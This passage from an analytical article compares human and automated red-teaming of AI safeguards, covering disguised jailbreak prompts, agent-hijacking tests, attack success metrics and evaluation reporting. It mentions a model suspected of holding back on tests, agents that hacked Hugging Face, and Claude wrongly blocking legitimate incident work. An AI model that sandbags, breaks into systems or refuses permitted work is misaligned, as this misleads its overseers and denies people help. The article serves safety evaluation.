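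This is the best evidence so far that software can outperform skilled people, but it comes from the developer of both the attacker and the target. It also concerns hijacking, and a model that resists planted instructions may still answer a harmful question from its own user. Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-Red isn't better than people in every respect, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would not produce. The comparison couldn't show this advantage because the scenarios were fixed in advance.

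The human testers' old attacks almost never work on newer models. When OpenAI replayed them on GPT-5.6, only one was graded a success, and the researchers attributed that to a grading error. GPT-Red, which could adapt its attacks, succeeded less than 4% of the time. Neither result measures how well a person who could adapt would do against GPT-5.6. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so a different attacker might succeed more often.

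### Expert-written and generated prompts side by side

A static test can also compare expert-written and automated prompts by sending both to the same models. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* did this with ten models, 180 FORTRESS prompts and 200 generated ones. The researchers sent each prompt as written and in two disguised versions, one simple and one elaborate. Human raters then decided whether each answer was unsafe. The table shows the median ASR across the models.

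| Version | FORTRESS prompts | Generated prompts |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 60.3% | 33.8% |
| Simple disguise | 63.5% | 51.5% |
| Elaborate disguise | 81.1% | 86.0% |

The experts led by 26.5 points when the prompts were used as written. But FORTRESS's writers had revised their prompts until a model gave a harmful answer, so many of those prompts already contained a disguise. The generated prompts were mostly plain requests until the researchers disguised them. This difference would explain why the simple disguise added 18 points to the generated set and only 3 to FORTRESS, and why the experts' lead disappeared once both sets had the elaborate disguise.

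The FORTRESS writers had practised on earlier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which also made eight of the ten models tested. As with the difference between Scale's two hand-written sets, trying prompts on live models while drafting them may matter more than whether a person or a program writes them.

The topics also differed. More than a third of the FORTRESS prompts are about explosives, while the generated set was divided equally between chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Topic can substantially affect the ASR, which had a median of 71.3% for chemical weapons and 55.1% for nuclear ones.

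The experiment therefore can't show that the gap comes from who wrote the prompts. A fairer experiment would give experts and software the same topics and the same number of attempts on the same practice models, then test both sets of prompts on other models. Even then, the choice of model would probably matter more than whether a person or software wrote the prompts. The generated prompts succeeded against Claude Opus 4 between 2% and 28% of the time, depending on the disguise, and against Mistral's small model between 89% and 96% of the time.

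Other reasons for caution are that several of the researchers had developed the software that generated the prompts, and that the paper is careless in places. For example, its reference list wrongly names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as one of FORTRESS's creators.

### Why the results conflict

Either people or software can do better on the same test, depending on how success is counted. Suppose five people each try the same ten requests, sending 20 messages per request. Each person gets a harmful answer to four requests, with one successful message for each, and together they cover nine of the ten. A program sends 200 messages per request and gets 120 harmful answers, spread over six requests. The program succeeds with 6% of its messages, compared with 2% for the people. It also succeeds on 60% of the requests, which is more than each person's 40% but less than the group's 90%.

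In Nasr and colleagues' contest, people collectively succeeded in every shared scenario, yet against some models fewer than 1% of their submissions worked. A company that wants to know whether anyone can break its model should look at the group's result. The success rate per submission is more useful for estimating how many failed attempts its monitoring would have a chance to detect.

Budgets are just as hard to match. *Render Before Reading* (2026), another study of hijacked AI agents, reports the cost of human red-teaming, which few papers do. Seven experts worked for 144 hours at a cost of about $20,000 and submitted 2,894 attack strategies, of which 386 (13%) succeeded against at least one model. That comes to about $139 an hour and $52 per successful strategy. The hourly figure is more than four times what Scale paid FORTRESS's writers, though it probably includes the fee of the company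 that recruited the experts.

OpenAI used about as much computing to train GPT-Red as it had used for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent production models, which is far more than most testers can afford. After training, each further test costs much less, so the cost per success depends on how many tests OpenAI runs with it. An outside auditor with $20,000 has to choose between hiring people and running software that somebody else has built.

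Incomplete human testing can also distort a comparison. The experts in *Render Before Reading* tried only 42 of its 45 test cases, and the paper counts their contribution to the other three as zero. Even if the experts broke every case they tried, their success rate across all 45 could not exceed 93%.

The studies also differ in the attackers' skill, the number of turns they had, the target model and the task. Li and colleagues compared experienced red-teamers, who could hold conversations with the model, with software that could not. Mulla and colleagues' manual group included anyone who visited a website, and OpenAI's attacker had trained on the same task it was tested on. The targets ranged from a small 2024 model to GPT-5.1, and the tasks ranged from revealing a password to explaining how to make a weapon. None of these studies compares people with software on harmful requests to a 2026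 model, the comparison that would most help a developer choosing between the two today.

The table gives the unit of success in each study.

| Study | Task | What counts as one success |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Harmful requests | A request for which any of up to three people, or the automated method, got a harmful answer |
| Mulla and colleagues | Puzzles | A user-puzzle pair in which the user eventually solved the puzzle |
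| Bozdemir and colleagues | Puzzles | A player who solved the puzzle |
| Nasr and colleagues, people as a group | Hijacking an agent | A scenario in which at least one person succeeded |
| Nasr and colleagues, search or one person | Hijacking an agent | A scenario in which that attacker succeeded |
| Panfilov and colleagues | Harmful requests | A request with at least one harmful answer in up to 25 attempts |
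| *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* | Unfaithful answers | A test sample on which the attack worked |
| Wallace and colleagues, comparison with people | Hijacking an agent | An attack that worked in its scenario |
| *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* | Harmful requests | A single answer that human raters judged unsafe |
| *Render Before Reading*, people only | Hijacking an agent | A submitted strategy that worked against at least one model |

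## Combining the two methods and reporting the result

Testers don't have to choose between people and software. Experts can decide what to ask and judge whether an answer is dangerous, and software can repeat the questions thousands of times on every new version of a model. A combined test goes round in a cycle:

1. Experts choose the harms and the attackers to imitate, then write seed prompts, each with a harmless twin and a rubric.
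2. Software makes variants of the seeds, sends them to each new release and grades the answers.
3. Experts read a sample of the answers and investigate surprises, such as a model that refuses a request in one wording and helps in another.
4. The experts turn new failures into seeds for the next release.
5. The tester retires prompts that no longer reveal anything.

### What can go wrong at each hand-over

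A seed gives the software the expert's wording but not the reason for it. For example, a fraud investigator may write a request that is dangerous only because of one detail about the victim. A variant without that detail reads like a good paraphrase, but answering it is not a safeguard failure. The expert can prevent this by adding a sentence to each seed that states what every variant must still ask for.

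Experts who review the answers often get only those that the judge flagged, so they never see the ones it missed. They may also defer to the judge's verdict if they can see it, so it is better to hide the verdict from them.

When testers turn failures into new seed prompts, the set gradually fills with prompts that target the last model's weaknesses. This makes comparisons between models unfair, just as drafting every prompt against one model does. To compare releases fairly, testers need to keep the original seeds unchanged and report results from the newer ones separately.

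Retiring a prompt because every model refuses it is risky, since a later model may not refuse it. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, has an automated test of whether an agent will help someone get past the checks that DNA-synthesis companies use. Earlier pre-release OpenAI models had refused every request, even with the separate biology filters off, so a tester short of time might have dropped the test. But an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of the requests with the filters off, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

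It is therefore safer to leave old prompts out of the headline score and keep them in a regression test, which takes little effort to run and checks that old failures haven't returned. *Security Stress Test* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, reports that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model still worked, unchanged, on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is another reason to keep old prompts. Scale AI, by contrast, retired its older set altogether.

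### A plan for 300 hours and 50,000 queries

Suppose a tester has 300 hours of expert time and 50,000 queries to test one model for four kinds of harm. A query is one message to the model under test, and running the attacker and judge models costs extra.

| Step | Expert hours | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the harms and attackers, and settle what counts as harmful | 20 | – |
| Write 80 seeds with twins and rubrics, at 1.5 hours each | 120 | – |
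| Have a second expert check the seeds and 200 variants | 30 | – |
| Send 20 variants of each seed, five times each | – | 8,000 |
| Send 20 variants of each harmless twin, once each | – | 1,600 |
| Run 20 adaptive conversations per seed, up to 12 messages each | – | 19,200 |
| Read 600 answers to the fixed prompts, at 5 minutes each | 50 | – |
| Investigate surprises | 60 | 11,600 |
| Write new seeds and retire old ones | 20 | – |
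| Repeat the fixed prompts and twins after the developer's fixes | – | 9,600 |

Seed writing is given the most time because new seeds add the most evidence. If variants of the same seed have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,600 fixed prompts have an effective sample size of about 152. Doubling the number of variants per seed would raise that only to about 156, while doubling the number of seeds would raise it to about 304. The 1.5 hours allowed per seed is slightly below the range of 1.6 to 3.2 hours implied by the earlier estimate for FORTRESS. This seems reasonable because these experts don't have to keep revising a prompt until a model fails.

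Suppose the judge flags 400 of the 8,000 answers to the fixed prompts. The experts read 200 of those and 400 of the other 7,600. They confirm 150 of the flagged answers (75%) and find 2 harmful ones among the rest (0.5%). The estimated number of harmful answers is then

400 × 0.75 + 7,600 × 0.005 = 338

This gives an attack success rate of about 4.2%, plus or minus roughly 3 percentage points, before allowing for errors in the grading estimates. The tester could claim that the model gives harmful answers to a few percent of fixed prompts like these. A two-percentage-point difference from another model could easily be due to chance.

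The claims about single harms are weaker because each harm has only 20 seeds. Even if none of them draws a harmful answer, up to 14% of similar seeds still might.

The adaptive conversations measure how many of the 80 seeds the software can break within 20 tries each. If it breaks 20 seeds, the rate is 25%, with a margin of about 9 points. Each try is another chance for the judge to raise a false alarm, so the experts should spend some of their 60 hours reading at least one claimed success for each broken seed. At ten minutes each, this would take about 13 hours even if the software broke all 80.

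The repeat run can show whether a fix works beyond the reported examples. The tester reports the failures on 40 of the seeds to the developer and withholds those on the other 40. Suppose 12 seeds in each half drew at least one harmful answer before the fix. If 2 of the reported seeds and 11 of the withheld ones still do afterward, the developer has mostly fixed only the reported examples.

For the next release, the harms and most of the seeds already exist, so the same test would need about 130 expert hours, plus time for any additional seeds. The plan doesn't cover other languages, and it can't show whether the developer would have closed a misuser's account.

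### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan carries out much of this cycle for its public website, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It runs competitions in which people attack AI models without knowing which ones they are, and it has paid over $1 million in prizes. Its researchers write tests using attacks from the competitions, keep the test items private, and run the tests on newly released models. By early December 2026, the site had 17 tests and reports on 78 models.

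Its chemical and biological safeguard tests use both single messages and conversations, and each covers 54 models. The main figure is the chance that one attempt succeeds. These are the results for three models released in November 2026:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are low, but they are for a single attempt. iAfrica, summarising a TechCrunch report, says the tracker also found that the chemical and biological safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

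A competition in November 2026 drew 4,508 participants, who sent 5.7 million messages in 12 days. About 2.8% of the messages worked, but only 26% of the participants had any success. The average participant sent more than 1,200 messages, so some may well have used software, and the results may not measure purely human attacks.

The scores could depend on which attacks Gray Swan takes from the competitions. An analysis of an earlier Gray Swan competition, which NIST, the US standards institute, helped carry out, found that successful attacks on well-guarded models were particularly likely to work on weaker models, but not the other way round. In the November competition, 11.4% of attempts on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded, compared with 0.3% on GPT-6.1 Terra. Equal numbers of attempts on both would produce 38 times as many successful attacks on Nemotron. A random sample of successful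 attacks would therefore consist mostly of attacks on weak models and might make strong models look better than they are. Choosing attacks that worked on the strongest models would reduce this problem.

Gray Swan told reporters that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. But it has a commercial interest in the companies it ranks. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises private red-teaming and safety training to model developers. The tracker's list of updates includes a Nemotron variant labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", apparently a version with Gray Swan's own protection. This is not evidence of favouritism, and Gray Swan published very bad results for ordinary Nemotron while developing tests with Nvidia. Still, a customer should want someone else to repeat any test on which Gray Swan's own product does well.

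In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI reports testing four leading models under identical conditions to find what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably. A cost is easier than a percentage to compare with a threat actor's resources, although a more skilled tester might find a cheaper way to jailbreak the same model.

### What developers do now

OpenAI relies heavily on software to write its prompts. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about biology, violence and hacking, written by GPT-Red and other attacker models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. This is a sensible precaution, because a model trained against one attacker may learn to resist only the kinds of prompts that attacker writes.

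In a separate test, attackers could respond to Astra's answers over several turns. If the limit was ten attempts, for example, Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI also reran jailbreaks from earlier testing and dropped two old tests of planted instructions because recent models did too well on them.

OpenAI still uses some human material. For one test set, it chose difficult conversations with real users that its existing models had not handled ideally, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. It also tests harmless requests, and reports that Astra refuses fewer of them than its predecessors while handling harmful ones more safely.

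Outside experts get little time to test a model. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report 18 days later, four days before the public release. OpenAI supplied several variants of the model with different safeguards switched on. Software ran SecureBio's benchmarks, and SecureBio's virology experts questioned the model by hand.

The early variant without biology filters refused only 2.1% of the requests in the DNA-screening test, while every variant with the full production safeguards refused all of them. Anyone testing only the finished product would have missed this problem. SecureBio argues that the model's own refusals still matter because an attacker might get past the filters and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted users. After SecureBio reported the result, OpenAI provided a new variant that refused every request even without the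 filters.

Some of the early variant's answers would also be hard for a judge to grade, because the model replaced the dangerous input with a harmless one and then kept helping. A judge that checked only for the dangerous material might mark these answers as safe, but SecureBio warned that the same help could apply to harmful inputs.

Expert and automated tests of a model's abilities can also give conflicting results. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's system card for those models, describes such a conflict in the biological results. OpenAI's own tests suggested very little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses, and two leading experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. Mowshowitz suspects that the model noticed the tests and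 held back. This is possible, but the evaluators also measured different skills, which alone could explain the conflicting results.

Anthropic also had an outside group, Gray Swan, test Claude Mythos Preview's resistance to planted instructions, using software that could refine an attack up to 200 times. Gray Swan and Anthropic found grading mistakes in one of the tests, and the published figures reflect the corrected grading.

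Safeguards can also change after a model's release. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports a test of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with dangerous and harmless biology questions. Refusals of the dangerous questions rose by almost 30% within three months. Google had added blocks to the model's API. The model answered the harmless questions as often as before, so the improvement didn't come from general overcaution. A score for "Gemini 3.1 Pro" without a date could therefore describe the safeguards before or after the change.

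### Private and public prompts

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This may be necessary, because the filter Qwen3Guard did far worse on new prompts than on public ones. Publishing jailbreaks that still work would also help the people the safeguards are meant to stop.

The case for publishing tests is that outsiders cannot find mistakes in private ones. Golchin and Wetter could find the near-copies in AdvBench only because it was public. If a private set had the same fault, buyers and regulators would have to trust its owner to notice. Gray Swan and Anthropic could correct their grading errors because they had access to the test, but a reader who saw only the final percentage could not have known the errors existed.

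One compromise is to split a set into public and private halves, as Scale did with FORTRESS. Li and colleagues removed sensitive and export-controlled material from the conversations in their 2024 study, then offered the remaining 2,912 prompts to researchers who apply for access. NIST will receive data from the Gray Swan competition that it helped analyse, including the participants' attack strategies, so a government body can study material that the public can't see.

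Developers also keep some information secret, and a tester who can't see it may be unable to explain a result. OpenAI gave the British AI Security Institute unreleased safeguard prototypes, models with some protections removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. It also switched off some safeguards during testing so the institute could examine the others separately. This access probably makes the test much better, but the public has to trust what the institute and OpenAI choose to publish.

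SecureBio publishes its methods and the dates and conditions of its access. Its reports also include a check against AEF-1, a transparency standard for independent evaluators, which SecureBio applies to every assessment along with additional rules of its own. Readers can then judge the set-up without seeing the dangerous questions, but they can't judge the quality of those questions.

It is probably best to keep prompts about weapons private and let an independent expert read a random sample of the prompts, answers and grades. A sample of a few hundred would be enough to reveal widespread duplication or bad grading. Secrecy is harder to justify for less dangerous subjects, and testers could publish those prompts once they stop using them.

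### What a report has to state

Several groups are working on common rules for reporting. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for how developers report tests of dangerous abilities, starting with chemistry and biology. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report false-positive rates on harmless prompts. It also recommends separate results for each main way they offer a model, since the same model can have different safeguards for different customers.

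The gap between Grok 4.1 Fast's results with and without reasoning in Cisco's tests shows why one result per model is not enough. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), Cisco's researchers found no public benchmark or model card that reported this kind of variation.

Reports also need the over-refusal rate, because refusing legitimate requests can itself cause harm. After OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face staff tried to use Claude to investigate. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Claude's guardrails misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used openly available models instead.

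Readers also need to know what was tested. NTI (2026), a security organisation helping to develop guidance on biological evaluations, distinguishes tests of a model, of a complete system, of its safeguards, and of how much AI improves people's performance. None of these directly measures biological risk. Readers need the instructions too, and Feffer and colleagues call results without them uninterpretable.

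A claim about Astra shows how to use such a list. OpenAI reported in its September 2026 post *Path to Astra* that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every answer that wasn't a refusal was harmful, the attack success rates were 8.5% and 41%. These figures probably come from the hacking part of the fixed jailbreak set in the system card, and the table is based on that assumption.

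| A report should state | For the 91.5% figure |
|---|---|
| The attacker imitated | Attacker models trying to get past safeguards; the test's description specifies no human attacker's skill or resources |
| Who wrote the prompts | GPT-Red and other attacker models, with half from an attacker not used for training data |
| How the tester selected them | OpenAI wanted prompts that would get past earlier GPT models |
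| The instructions | To jailbreak those earlier models; the description doesn't include the wording |
| Turns | The prompts are fixed and can't adapt to Astra's answers |
| Attempts | The share of attacks refused; the description doesn't give the number of tries per prompt |
| The judge and its error rate | Neither is in the description |
| Over-refusal | OpenAI reports it for harmless requests in general, but not with this figure |
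| Version and safeguards | The main model without production filters; figures for older models may come from later versions of them |
| Date | The system card is from 3 September 2026; the description doesn't date the test run |

How the prompts were selected matters most here. OpenAI acknowledges that the earlier models were bound to do badly, because its attackers designed the prompts to beat them. Astra is probably better at resisting such attacks, especially as OpenAI also reports an improvement against adaptive attackers it had not used in training. But the 32.5-point gap is probably larger than the real difference between the models. A fairer comparison would give the attackers the same number of attempts to write prompts against Astra as against Sol, then send both sets of prompts to both models.
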